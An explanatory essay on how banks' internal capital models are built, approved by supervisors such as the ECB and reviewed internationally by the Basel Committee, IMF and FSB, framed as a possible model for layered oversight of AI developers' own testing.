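# Bank internal risk models, their supervisors and international reviewers, and whether AI oversight could copy the arrangement

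## Why banks must hold capital, and who checks the sums

Bank capital rules set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. The owners' money takes losses first, so a bank with enough of it can make bad loans and still repay everyone it owes. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate part of this requirement with internal models, the banks' own statistical methods for estimating their losses. Supervisors, the authorities that oversee individual banks, approve and test those models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) then review the national rules and the supervisors. Some writers on AI governance have proposed a similar arrangement for advanced AI, in which developers would test their own systems for dangerous abilities, government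 bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would check the tests, and an international body would check the governments.

Banks are closely regulated because they take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for years. When a bank fails, people can lose access to savings, credit and payments all at once. Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), in *Bank regulation and supervision*, a lecture by three members of the Basel Committee's secretariat, count more than 150 systemic banking crises since 1970. They cite an estimate that the median loss of output in high-income countries is about 35% of GDP, added up over three years. To prevent runs, governments insure small deposits and central banks lend to banks that need cash. This protection lets banks take more risk because the public will bear part of the loss, which is part of the reason for capital rules.

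### Capital and risk-weighted assets

In its simplest form, a bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. For example, a bank that funds 1,000 million of loans and other assets with 940 million from depositors and other lenders and 60 million from its shareholders has 60 million of capital.

| Millions | At the start | After losses of 40 | After losses of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank owns | 1,000 | 960 | 920 |
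| What it owes depositors and lenders | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| Capital | 60 | 20 | −20 |

A loss of 40 million falls entirely on the shareholders, but a loss of 80 million leaves the bank 20 million short of what it owes. In a bank run, depositors who suspect such a shortfall rush to withdraw their money, because the bank will pay the early ones in full and leave the late ones to share whatever remains.

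The bank has lent out the 60 million along with everything else, rather than keeping it as cash. It counts as capital because the shareholders cannot ask for it back. It absorbs losses automatically, since writing off a bad loan immediately reduces the shareholders' claim. Regulators also count certain kinds of debt that are repaid only after depositors if the bank fails, but the core is common equity (ordinary shareholders' money).

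How much capital is enough depends on what the bank owns. A portfolio of government bonds and a portfolio of loans to new restaurants may be the same size and need very different cushions. So regulators multiply each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk, the risk weight, and call the total the bank's risk-weighted assets. The basic capital requirement is 8% of that total. Take a loan of 100 million to a company, with a risk weight of 100%:

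100 million × 100% × 8% = 8 million

For a loan of 100 million with a risk weight of 100%, the bank must fund at least 8 million with capital and may borrow the other 92 million. Esho and colleagues do the same calculation for a home loan with a weight of 30%. On a loan of 100 million, the minimum is then 2.4 million of capital.

The difference matters to shareholders. Suppose the loan earns 1 million a year after costs. That is a return of 12.5% on 8 million of capital, but nearly 42% on 2.4 million. Whoever sets the risk weight can therefore greatly change how profitable the lending looks.

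Under the standardised approach, the regulator fixes a percentage weight for each class of asset. Under the internal models approach, the bank estimates some of the inputs to the weight itself, such as the probability that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. In both cases, the capital requirement is meant to cover unexpected losses. The bank should already have set money aside in its accounts for the bad loans it expects.

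Nobody derived the level of the capital requirement from a formula, and Esho and colleagues call the process of setting it "as much art as science". The estimates they review of the best level of capital range from about 10% of risk-weighted assets, counting common equity alone, to around 20% on a slightly wider definition. Banks must now hold capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, including at least 4.5 percentage points of common equity. Regulators add buffers on top, which are larger for the biggest international banks.

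### From the failures of 1974 to Basel III

In the early 1970s each country wrote its own capital rules, and they differed widely. In 1974 Franklin National Bank collapsed in the United States and Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany. Herstatt had lost heavily on foreign-exchange trading, much of it through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. The official *History* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks in Basel, links the Basel Committee's creation to these failures, which had shown how weak the supervision of banks' business abroad was. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Committee by the end of 1974, and it first met in February 1975. Its first notable document, the Concordat of 1975, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between the home supervisor, in the country where the group is based, and the host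 supervisor, in the country where the office is.

That left the problem of how to count the capital of a group that spans several countries. Say a parent bank has 20 million of equity and puts 10 million into a foreign subsidiary. Their separate balance sheets show 30 million of equity in total, but the group has only 20 million, and a 10 million loss at the subsidiary would reduce the equity on both by 10 million. In 1978 the Committee concluded that supervisors should judge the group on one combined balance sheet. Combining accounts was awkward while every country defined capital differently, which Esho and colleagues say was one reason the Committee moved towards a common rule.

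Latin America's debt crisis in the early 1980s helped prompt international capital rules, because it came as capital ratios at the main international banks were falling. The accord of July 1988, now known as Basel I, gave banks until the end of 1992 to raise their capital to 8% of risk-weighted assets. It was also meant to stop banks from countries with lax requirements from undercutting their foreign rivals. According to the Basel Committee, virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually adopted the framework, including countries that were not members.

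The weights in Basel I were coarse. A loan to almost any private company carried 100%, whether the borrower was a financially sound multinational or a firm close to bankruptcy. The accord also dealt only with credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay.

An amendment of January 1996, which took effect at the end of 1997, extended the capital rules to market risk, the risk that the bonds, shares and currencies a bank trades lose value. For the first time, a bank that met strict quantitative and qualitative standards could use its own model to set a capital requirement. The models estimated value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%.

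Basel II, which the Committee released in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation, extended the use of internal models to lending and to operational risk (such as fraud and computer failures), subject to the supervisor's approval. The Committee wanted capital requirements to follow real risks more closely and adapt to new financial products. It also hoped that the chance to lower their requirements through better measurement would encourage banks to spend money on data, staff and controls.

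This argument has merit. A bank knows its borrowers far better than a regulator with a table of percentages does, and a single weight for all companies gives it a reason to drop its safest customers, who pay the least interest, in favour of riskier ones. But as the loan above shows, the bank also gains most from a low risk estimate, so the scheme depends on someone else being able to check the estimate.

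The Basel Committee acknowledges that during the financial crisis of 2007–09 a wide range of people stopped believing the risk-weighted ratios that banks reported. Basel III, first published in December 2010, required more common equity and added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. At the 3% minimum leverage ratio, the home loan that needed 2.4 million of capital now needs 3 million. The Committee's revisions, completed in 2017, also limited how far a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement.

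### What each checker can see and order

A bank's capital figure starts with its model builders, the analysts who work directly with the loan records, trading positions and code. They choose the data and assumptions within the rules. They have no authority to give orders, but their choices affect every later number.

Other bank employees then check the builders' work. Validators, who are independent of the builders, test whether the model does its job, and they can open the same files and rerun the same calculations. Internal auditors check whether builders and validators followed the bank's procedures. Depending on the bank, a validator may be able to block a model or insist on a correction. But neither group can change the legal requirement, and the bank pays both. Disagreements go up to its management and board, who also answer to shareholders for the return on capital.

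The supervisor is the first outsider to check a bank's sums. In the United States, three federal agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) share this job with state agencies. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Under its global minimum standard for supervision, the Basel Committee expects a supervisor to have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records, and the power to raise an individual bank's requirements. The supervisor also decides whether the bank may use an internal model. According to the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision*, examiners "do not run or manage banks", but they require corrective action when a bank handles its risks poorly.

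Esho and colleagues judge that supervisors' most significant weakness in recent crises has perhaps been a failure to act on problems they had already diagnosed. Some lacked the legal power, or worked under laws that tied intervention to fixed thresholds and invited court challenges. Others had the power but kept waiting for better data that never came, or doubted that their own institution would back them. As memories of the last crisis fade, bank lobbying also becomes more effective and supervisors become more constrained. Esho and colleagues also note that the public rarely sees a successful intervention, so the visible record leans towards failures.

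### Writing the rules and overseeing the banks

Regulation means writing the rules that banks must follow, such as the 8% minimum. Supervision means overseeing a particular bank by reading its records, questioning its managers and deciding whether its model is good enough. The Federal Reserve compares supervisors to referees, who watch the game and warn players but do not play, though unlike referees, supervisors must also judge risks that no rule anticipated. A country can have excellent rules and timid supervisors, or the reverse, and international reviewers assess the two separately.

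The Basel Committee's main review, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, compares a member's domestic regulations with the Basel minimum and identifies material gaps, as the Committee's *RCAP* page describes. A separate strand examines how individual banks calculate their ratios, to see whether the results are comparable across countries. Das and Byres (2024), in *Basel Committee at 50*, note that before 2012 the Committee had never put its members through peer review; it left implementation to each country and assessment to the IMF and the World Bank. Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee, and he and Das defend the programme warmly, but they also report that some members resisted it, citing national interests or complaining that the assessments were too mechanical.

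These reviews have no legal force, because under its *Charter* the Basel Committee has no "formal supranational authority" and its decisions are not legally binding. Its members, 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, decide by consensus and promise to put the standards into national law through their own rule-making. According to Das and Byres, members oversee more than 90% of global banking assets, so the standards apply very widely when members keep that promise. If a member breaks it, the Committee can publish the fact but cannot fine the member, and it has no authority over any bank.

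The IMF, which unlike the Basel Committee is a treaty organisation, reviews how countries supervise their banks. It does this through the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which it has run since 1999, jointly with the World Bank in developing and emerging economies. IMF teams can grade a country's supervisors against the 29 principles in the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). The Committee presents these principles as a minimum standard for all countries, but warns that supervision cannot, and should not, guarantee that banks will not fail.

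According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program* FAQ page, the program's teams commonly receive confidential data on each bank's balance sheet and samples of supervisors' examination reports. They do not ask for proprietary information when they visit banks, which would normally rule out a close look at a model's code. According to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*, countries with systemically important financial sectors must take part, 33 of them every five years and a further group every ten. Only the financial stability assessment is compulsory for these countries. Grading against the Core Principles is voluntary, and all the recommendations are advisory.

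The FSB deals with both rules and oversight. The G20 governments created it in 2009 out of an older forum, and it brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the European Union, along with the IMF, the World Bank and standard-setters such as the Basel Committee. In the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), members commit to implementing international standards and undergoing peer reviews, which draw on IMF reports among other evidence. Under Article 23, the charter creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB's articles of association (2013) also allow members to opt out of any activity that conflicts with their own law or policy, and the FSB (2026) repeated in its latest annual financial report that its decisions are not binding.

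FSB members have also promised to undergo an IMF assessment every five years. *Leading by Example*, the FSB's public record of how members are doing, lists July 2013 as the date of Argentina's most recent completed assessment as of May 2024. The FSB says the country's IMF loan programme had made scheduling difficult.

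## The figures a bank's risk model produces

Banks use separate models for trading and lending because they lose money differently in each. The shares, bonds and currencies that a bank trades change price every day, so a trading model forecasts losses over days. Most borrowers pay as agreed for years and a few default, so a credit model forecasts losses over a year. Both kinds of model turn thousands of positions into an amount of money, which helps determine the bank's capital requirement.

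### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A portfolio's one-day 99% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that its loss exceeds on no more than 1% of days. A bank with a value-at-risk of 10 million should therefore lose more than 10 million on at most one trading day in a hundred. Its value-at-risk would be the same whether it lost 11 million or 500 million on that day.

Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, or 25 days in every 1,000. The table compares the two measures for a pair of positions over 1,000 days.

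| Millions | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each of 980 days | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on each of 15 days | 10 | 10 |
| Loss on each of the other 5 days | 10 | 500 |
| 99% value-at-risk | 10 | 10 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 8 | 106 |

Position A never loses more than 10 million, and Position B does so on only five days in 1,000, which is within the permitted ten. Any figure below 10 million would be too low, because both positions lose at least that much on 20 days. So both have a value-at-risk of 10 million. For the expected shortfall, add up the losses on the worst 25 days and divide by 25:

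Position A: (20 × 10 million + 5 × 0) ÷ 25 = 8 million

Position B: (5 × 500 million + 15 × 10 million + 5 × 0) ÷ 25 = 106 million

Position A's expected shortfall is below its value-at-risk only because its worst 25 days include five without a loss. When losses follow the bell curve, the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 standard deviations for the 99% value-at-risk and 2.34 for the 97.5% expected shortfall. They differ more when huge losses are more common than the bell curve predicts. A trader can build something like Position B by selling insurance against rare events, such as the default of a large company. If capital requirements depended on value-at-risk alone, the bank would need no more capital for Position B than for Position A.

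Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a chapter of its standard for market risk, banks must calculate a 97.5% expected shortfall every day. The Committee does not require a particular type of model. In historical simulation, a bank applies price changes from past periods, one by one, to its current positions and ranks the resulting losses. In Monte Carlo simulation, the bank instead uses thousands of random price changes drawn from an assumed probability distribution.

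Either method can miss a loss that the data do not contain. Suppose a bank estimates Position B's expected shortfall from the last 250 trading days. If each day is independent of the others, there is a 29% chance that those days include no loss of 500 million. In that case, the bank would calculate an expected shortfall of about 6 million instead of 106 million.

The Basel standard reduces this danger by requiring banks to use data from a period of stress. A bank must search a history that goes back at least to 2007, find the 12 months in which its present portfolio would have lost the most, and base the figure on those months. But the worst 2.5% of a year's trading days is only about six days. Because the basic forecast covers ten days and the Committee allows banks to use overlapping ten-day periods, several of the six worst observations may come from the same two weeks.

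The Committee also lengthens the forecast period for positions that are harder to sell. The period is 10 days for the share prices of large companies, 60 days for the extra interest on low-rated corporate bonds, and up to 120 days for some other risks. The main part of the market-risk requirement is the higher of the latest result and the average of the last 60 days multiplied by at least 1.5.

### The credit-risk formula

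For lending, Basel II introduced the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), in which a bank grades its borrowers and estimates how often those in each grade default. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes three estimates:

- Probability of default (PD) is the average percentage of borrowers in a grade who default within a year.
- Loss given default (LGD) is the percentage of the debt that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted, after it has sold any collateral and recovered what it can.
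- Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe at that point, including any part of an unused credit line that it is likely to draw first.

Multiplying the three figures gives the expected loss. On a loan of 100 million with a default probability of 1% and a loss given default of 45%, the expected loss is 0.45 million a year. The bank should already have provided for that amount, so its capital only needs to cover the unexpected loss, which is the gap between the expected loss and the loss in a very bad year. The Committee sets the loss in a very bad year at the 99.9% value-at-risk over one year, so losses should exceed the bank's capital on average once in a thousand years.

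The Committee adapted models by Robert Merton and Oldrich Vasicek to estimate how much worse a very bad year would be than an average one. In Merton's model, a company defaults when its assets become worth less than it owes. In the Basel version, their value depends partly on the company's own fortunes and partly on a single factor common to all borrowers, which can represent the state of the world economy. In a large portfolio of small loans, the individual fortunes cancel out, and only the common factor makes one year much worse than another.

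The capital requirement for a loan to a company, as a share of the exposure, is K:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability of default within one year | The bank |
| LGD | Loss given default | The regulator under the foundation version of IRB, the bank under the advanced version |
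| EAD | Exposure at default | The regulator's rules under the foundation version, the bank's estimate under the advanced version |
| M | Effective maturity, the loan's remaining life in years | Fixed at 2.5 years under the foundation version of 2004, calculated for each loan under the advanced version |
| R | Correlation, or how strongly the borrower's assets move with the common factor | The regulator |
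| b | Adjustment that makes longer loans need more capital | The regulator |
| 0.999 | Confidence level | The regulator |
| N | Function that gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value | Mathematics |
| G | The reverse of N, which turns a probability back into a value | Mathematics |

Two further formulas supply R and b. For companies with annual sales of at least €50 million, leaving out a term too small to matter, they are:

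R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD)

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Inside N, G(PD) converts the average default probability into a threshold, the point to which the company's assets must fall before it defaults. The term with G(0.999) moves the threshold to where it would be if the common factor were at its worst level in a thousand years. N converts the result back into a probability, the probability of default in that year. Multiplying by the loss given default gives the loss in the bad year, and subtracting PD × LGD removes the expected loss. The final factor adjusts for the length of the loan, since a borrower has more time to deteriorate during a long loan.

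The Committee chose a single common factor so that the capital for a loan would depend only on that loan. More advanced models take account of the whole portfolio, but the Committee judged them too complex for most banks and supervisors. As a result, a bank that lends mostly to shipping companies gets the same risk weights as one that lends to every industry. The Committee expects the bank to deal with that concentration itself, and the supervisor to step in if it does not.

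### What a lower estimate saves

A bank might lend 100 million to a large company, with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. One analyst might put the borrower in a grade with a 1% default probability and another in a grade with 0.5%.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in the very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (× 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
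| After subtracting the expected loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.260 | 1.334 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital for the loan | 7.39 million | 5.57 million |

The results match the 92.32% and 69.61% in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). A later table in the Committee's *Application guidance* uses a loss given default of 40% and gives 82.06% and 61.88%. These are eight-ninths of the older figures because the risk weight is proportional to the loss given default.

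Halving the estimated default probability reduces the capital required for this loan by 1.8 million, or about a quarter. Across 10 billion of similar loans, the reduction is about 182 million. If each 100 million of loans earns 1 million a year after costs, the return on capital rises from 13.5% to 18%, although the borrowers are the same.

The saving is less than half partly because halving the average default probability does not halve the probability for the very bad year. If the correlation and the maturity factor stayed at their values for the 1% grade, the bad-year probability would fall from 14.0% to about 8.7%, and the capital by about 37%. Two of the regulator's adjustments reduce the saving further, to a quarter. The formula gives safer companies a higher correlation, because they are more likely to fail because of a recession than because of troubles of their own, and a larger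 maturity factor, because their credit has more room to worsen before the loan matures.

The estimate of default probability has the largest proportional effect on the risk weight for the safest borrowers. In the older table, cutting the probability from 0.10% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight from 29.65% to 19.65%, a reduction of about a third. Among 1,000 companies, the higher probability means one default a year on average, and the lower means one every two years. A bank would need a very large group of such companies or a very long record to know which estimate was right.

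### What the bank estimates and what the regulator fixes

The Basel Committee derived the correlations for large companies from default records that supervisors in the Group of Ten countries had collected. It found that correlations fell as default probabilities rose. It also set them higher for larger firms, though it conceded that the evidence on size was inconclusive.

For loans to households, the Committee based the formula's correlations, which banks cannot change, partly on banks' own models. It collected the capital figures that large international banks had calculated for their own purposes, along with supervisors' records of losses, and looked for correlations that would roughly reproduce both. It settled on 0.15 for home loans and 0.04 for revolving credit such as credit cards.

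A bank has more freedom under the advanced version of IRB than under the foundation version. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* currently sets a foundation bank's loss given default at 40% for ordinary unsecured loans to companies, 45% for those to financial firms and 75% for loans that rank behind other debts. An advanced bank may use its own estimate, but no lower than 25% for an unsecured loan to a company. With a default probability of 1%, reducing the loss given default from 45% to 25% would cut the capital for the 100 million loan from 7.39 million to 4.10 million. Both versions require a default probability of at least 0.05%, except for loans to governments.

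Estimating the loss given default also takes more judgement. The formula converts an average default probability into one for a very bad year, but it does not do the same for losses after default, which tend to be higher in a recession because collateral is worth less. The Committee considered a standard conversion but decided banks' methods were changing too quickly for one, so it asked banks using the advanced approach to supply a figure that already reflected a downturn instead.

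The regulator leaves more of the calculation to the bank for trading than for lending. Under the market-risk standard, the bank designs the whole forecasting model, and the Committee fixes the confidence level, the forecast periods and the use of a stress period. The Committee also limits how much a bank can reduce its figure by assuming that losses on, say, shares and currencies will not happen together. The bank calculates one expected shortfall with its own assumptions about how losses coincide and another that adds up the separate risks, and must use the average. If the first is 100 million and the second 160 million, the figure is 130 million.

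### Checking the figures against events

A bank learns its trading profit or loss on each of about 250 trading days a year. If its 99% value-at-risk is right, the loss should exceed it on two or three of those days. Supervisors can count these exceptions, and ten in a year would be strong evidence against the model. Expected shortfall is harder to check because it depends on the size of the losses on a few very bad days. The Basel Committee still tests trading models with a daily 99% value-at-risk, although it bases the capital requirement on expected shortfall. The test uses recent market data, so it does not directly check the stressed ten-day figure that determines the requirement.

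Evidence from defaults takes longer to accumulate. The Basel Committee's disclosure rules include a template for comparing estimated default probabilities with actual defaults in each portfolio. But the Committee's own formula implies that a single year's comparison can be very misleading. The next table applies the Committee's model to a very large group of similar companies.

| Kind of year | Default rate if the true average is 1% | Default rate if the true average is 0.5% |
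|---|---|---|
| Middling (half of years are worse) | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| One in 10 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| One in 100 | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| One in 1,000 | 14.0% | 9.8% |

Average default rates are much higher than the rate in a typical year because a few terrible years pull them up. Suppose a bank gives companies a default probability of 0.5% when the true average is 1%. In about half of all years, no more than 0.5% of them would default, and the bank's estimate would look accurate or even cautious. The error could go unnoticed through a decade of good years, though a record that spans several recessions could expose it.

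A once-in-a-thousand-years loss is too rare to test directly, because each year produces only one result for a bank's whole loan portfolio. Suppose losses exceed a bank's capital once in a hundred years, rather than once in a thousand as the Committee intended. The bank would still have an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without such a loss, compared with 98% if the model were right. Twenty years without one would therefore be very weak evidence that the model is right.

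Pooling the records of many banks helps less than it might seem to. Fifty banks over 20 years provide 1,000 annual results, but in the Committee's model a common factor drives the bad years at all of them. If that factor stayed favourable for all 20 years, all 50 banks would look safe.

The Basel Committee says it set the confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in banks' estimates and in the model itself. The size of this margin for error in the requirement is a judgement, since there are no observations from which to calculate it. Operational-risk models had the same difficulty because they also had to estimate very rare losses.

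Banks' models for estimating defaults among the bonds and shares they trade also use a 99.9% confidence level over one year. The Basel Committee's market-risk standard acknowledges that robust direct validation of these models by standard backtesting "will not be possible". It tells banks to rely more on stress tests, on changing the assumptions to see how far the result moves, and on imagined events worse than any in the historical record. The bank and its supervisor decide together which checks to carry out.

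## How a supervisor approves a bank's model

A bank may use its own model to set its capital requirement only with its supervisor's permission. That permission is a legal decision by an outside authority, which can attach conditions and later withdraw it. The bank validates and audits the model internally, and the supervisor reads the resulting reports but can reach a different conclusion.

In the EU, the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), a 2013 law that the EU last overhauled in 2024, sets the conditions for permission. Under Article 143, the European Central Bank (ECB) must grant permission to use a credit model if the bank meets the conditions. Many of the conditions are broad, so the ECB (2026) publishes a guide to internal models, last revised in June, that explains how it interprets the law for the large banks it supervises. Banks may comply in other ways if they can show that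 these also meet the legal requirements.

### One application, from start to finish

A bank may want to use its own default probabilities for loans to medium-sized companies. If it is applying for the first time, Article 145 requires it to show that it has managed risks and approved loans for at least three years with rating systems broadly in line with the rules. During that time, the bank still calculates its capital requirement with the standardised approach, so the model doesn't save it any capital. The supervisor gets a record to examine, but can learn little from three good years about default rates in a recession.

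The bank then prepares its documents, which the ECB expects to be complete enough for a qualified outsider to understand the model's assumptions and limits and to rebuild it. The bank must also keep a register that lists each model's owner, main weaknesses and any restrictions on its use.

The bank's validators then check the model. In a large bank, the ECB wants them to work in a separate unit from the builders and report to a different senior manager. They compare predicted default rates with actual ones and test how well the ratings separate borrowers who default from those who don't. They also look at how often staff override the ratings and confirm that the code exactly reproduces the documented model. The bank must validate a model before its first use and every year afterwards. If its own validators or auditors still consider the model materially out of line with the rules, the ECB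 treats the application as not ready to investigate.

The bank's senior managers and executive board must both approve the main features of the model. The ECB expects board members to be able to challenge the model and considers it best practice to record their debates in the minutes. Internal auditors assess the risks in the whole rating system every year and examine every part of it in depth at least every three years.

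The bank must also pass the use test in Article 144, which requires its internal ratings and loss estimates to play an essential role in approving loans and managing risk. The test is meant to make a false estimate cost the bank money. The 100 million loan from the previous section has a true default probability of 1% and a loss given default of 45%. Putting the probability at 0.5% would reduce the capital the bank needs by 1.8 million. If shareholders' money costs 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, that would save the bank about 0.18 million a year. But if the bank also used the 0.5% figure to set the interest rate, it would charge 0.225 million a year too little to cover expected defaults, which is more than it would save.

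In practice, the test is looser. The ECB requires banks to use the ratings when they make lending decisions, set lending policies and monitor borrowers. When pricing loans, banks need only consider using the ratings, but they must justify a decision not to. They may also remove regulatory adjustments, such as the allowance for a recession, from the figures they use internally if they explain and document the difference. These exceptions are reasonable, because a capital figure is deliberately cautious and a price should reflect the expected cost. But they also allow a bank to keep one estimate for its supervisor and a somewhat different one for its business.

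When a bank applies for approval, it must already be running the model, either in its live computer systems or in a parallel copy, and producing estimates and capital figures for the loans the model covers. Investigators from the supervisor then examine the model at the bank. For trading models, the Basel Committee says supervisors or external auditors should at least confirm that the bank's own validation works, that people independent of the traders have checked the formulas, and that the model suits the bank's business. They should also review the backtesting results and have access to the model's specifications and parameters. Supervisors may insist on a period of live testing before the model counts towards the capital requirement.

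The ECB often approves a model with conditions. It may impose an obligation, which requires the bank to correct a fault by a deadline. It may also impose a limitation, which restricts the model until the bank has corrected the fault, for example by excluding some loans or raising an estimate. If the bank ignores either, the ECB may revoke the permission. The ECB may also make recommendations, which have no legal force.

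### Changes to an approved model

Banks revise their models as borrowers, products and data change. In the EU, a bank needs approval for a material change or extension and only has to notify the supervisor of a smaller one. The bank classifies each change itself, partly by its effect on risk-weighted assets, which gives it a chance to avoid scrutiny. EU rules therefore forbid it from splitting a material change into several small ones and require it to choose the higher category when in doubt. The ECB also expects a second unit within the bank to confirm the classification.

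This system produced a long queue of applications. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026), which drafts technical standards under EU banking law, concluded that their number had strained supervisors and delayed banks in correcting faults. The ECB (2026) carried out 74 on-site model investigations in 2025, and more than 90% of them followed a bank's request for a first approval or a material change. In March 2026 the EBA proposed standards under which far fewer changes would count as material.

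Also in March, the ECB announced that from 1 October 2026 it would let banks start using a material change to a credit model soon after they submit a complete application. The bank's internal control staff must first credibly confirm that the new version complies with the rules. The ECB will not investigate every such change on site, though it can still make a bank wait for an investigation in sensitive cases. Until the ECB has investigated a changed model, the model may not reduce risk weights below 98% of their current level.

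For example, a bank with 10 billion of loans at an average risk weight of 50% needs 400 million of capital at the 8% minimum. If a new version of its model reduced the average weight to 40%, the requirement would fall to 320 million. Under the 98% floor, it would fall only to 392 million until the ECB had examined the new version on site. The floor removes most of the reward for an overoptimistic change. It has no effect on a change that raises the average weight to 55% when 65% would be right, so in that case the ECB depends on the bank's internal checks or its own later monitoring.

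### Approval desk by desk

The Basel Committee's newer market-risk rules let a supervisor approve or reject a trading model for each trading desk, a group of traders who follow a defined strategy. The bank as a whole must first show that its risk controls are sound. It then nominates desks in writing. It may not leave out a desk on the grounds that the standardised approach would give that desk a lower capital requirement, and any desk it leaves out stays on the standardised approach for at least a year.

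Each nominated desk has to pass two tests every quarter. One is backtesting, which compares the model's forecasts with later profits and losses. The other is profit-and-loss attribution, which compares the daily profit or loss implied by the risk model with the figure from the detailed pricing systems that traders use to value their positions. The risk model may represent the same markets more simply, and a large gap suggests that it has omitted something that affects the desk's results. A desk that fails moves to the standardised approach, so the supervisor no longer has to choose between tolerating one bad model and rejecting the bank's whole system.

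Banks disliked these tests from the start. ISDA's *Market at Risk* (2016), an article by the trade association for derivatives dealers, estimated that market-risk capital would rise by 50% if every desk won approval and by 140% if none did. The Basel Committee had estimated about 40%. ISDA also estimated that a foreign-exchange desk that lost approval could need 6.2 times as much capital. The industry's estimates came from the banks that would have to hold the extra capital. Even so, a supervisor may hesitate to fail a desk if one failed test could multiply its capital requirement.

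ISDA's stronger complaint was that the 2016 standard described the attribution test in two incompatible ways. Under one, the test mainly checked whether the risk model included the right market prices. Under the other, it also checked whether the model calculated their effects accurately, which would have been harder to pass. ISDA also warned that the test could fail sound models.

The Committee kept the test in the version that took effect in January 2023. The EU has been slower to apply the new rules. According to Finadium's *ECB updates internal models guide for revised Basel framework*, by July 2025 the European Commission had postponed them until the start of 2026 and intended to delay them for another year. The ECB's June 2026 guide still has separate chapters for models under the old and new rules.

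### What the ECB found in approved models

The ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited models that national authorities had approved under differing interpretations of the rules. It launched its Targeted Review of Internal Models in 2016 to find out whether those models complied with the law and gave comparable results. Its teams did the on-site work between 2017 and 2019 (ECB, 2021), and the project ended in 2021.

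| Result of the Targeted Review | Figure |
|---|---|
| On-site investigations | 200 |
| Banks | 65 |
| Findings (faults that needed attention) | More than 5,800 |
| Share of findings from on-site investigations in the two most severe categories | About 30% |
| Supervisory decisions issued or in preparation | 253 |
| Share of those decisions with at least one limitation | 74% |
| Estimated change in risk-weighted assets under the models reviewed | +12%, or about €275 billion |

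At the 8% minimum, €275 billion of risk-weighted assets requires €22 billion of capital. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) nevertheless concluded that banks could keep using their models, with restrictions on some. It also attributed some findings to unclear rules or national differences in interpretation, so a finding did not always mean a bank had been careless. The 12% figure also does not directly measure how far the models had understated losses, because some restrictions were a response to missing evidence.

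Banks' estimates were weakest where they had the least data. In models for households and small firms, 95% of the investigations that examined loss given default found at least one serious fault in it, compared with 67% for the probability of default. For loans to larger companies and financial firms, where defaults are rare, 96% of investigations found a serious fault in at least one of these two estimates. About 60% of the market-risk investigations found a serious fault in the value-at-risk method. Supervisors had already approved all of these models.

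The review also found many faults in banks' validation units, and in 2021 the ECB asked banks to strengthen those units further. Its new approval process for model changes gives them more responsibility. The ECB justifies this by saying that the review and later repairs substantially improved both the models and the staff who check them. It has published no comparable set of investigations since then that outsiders could use to test this claim.

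### Model-risk guidance and resident examiners in the United States

American supervisors have also published general advice on all the models a bank uses, including those that don't affect its capital requirement. The best-known version was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. It recommended "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with enough knowledge, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed.

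On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies withdrew other documents at the same time, including the OCC's examination handbook on model risk, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

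The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of effective challenge. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion of assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The agencies judge validation by its rigour, however the bank is organised, while the ECB expects a large bank to separate its validators from its builders. The US agencies also accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, provided the bank considers limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

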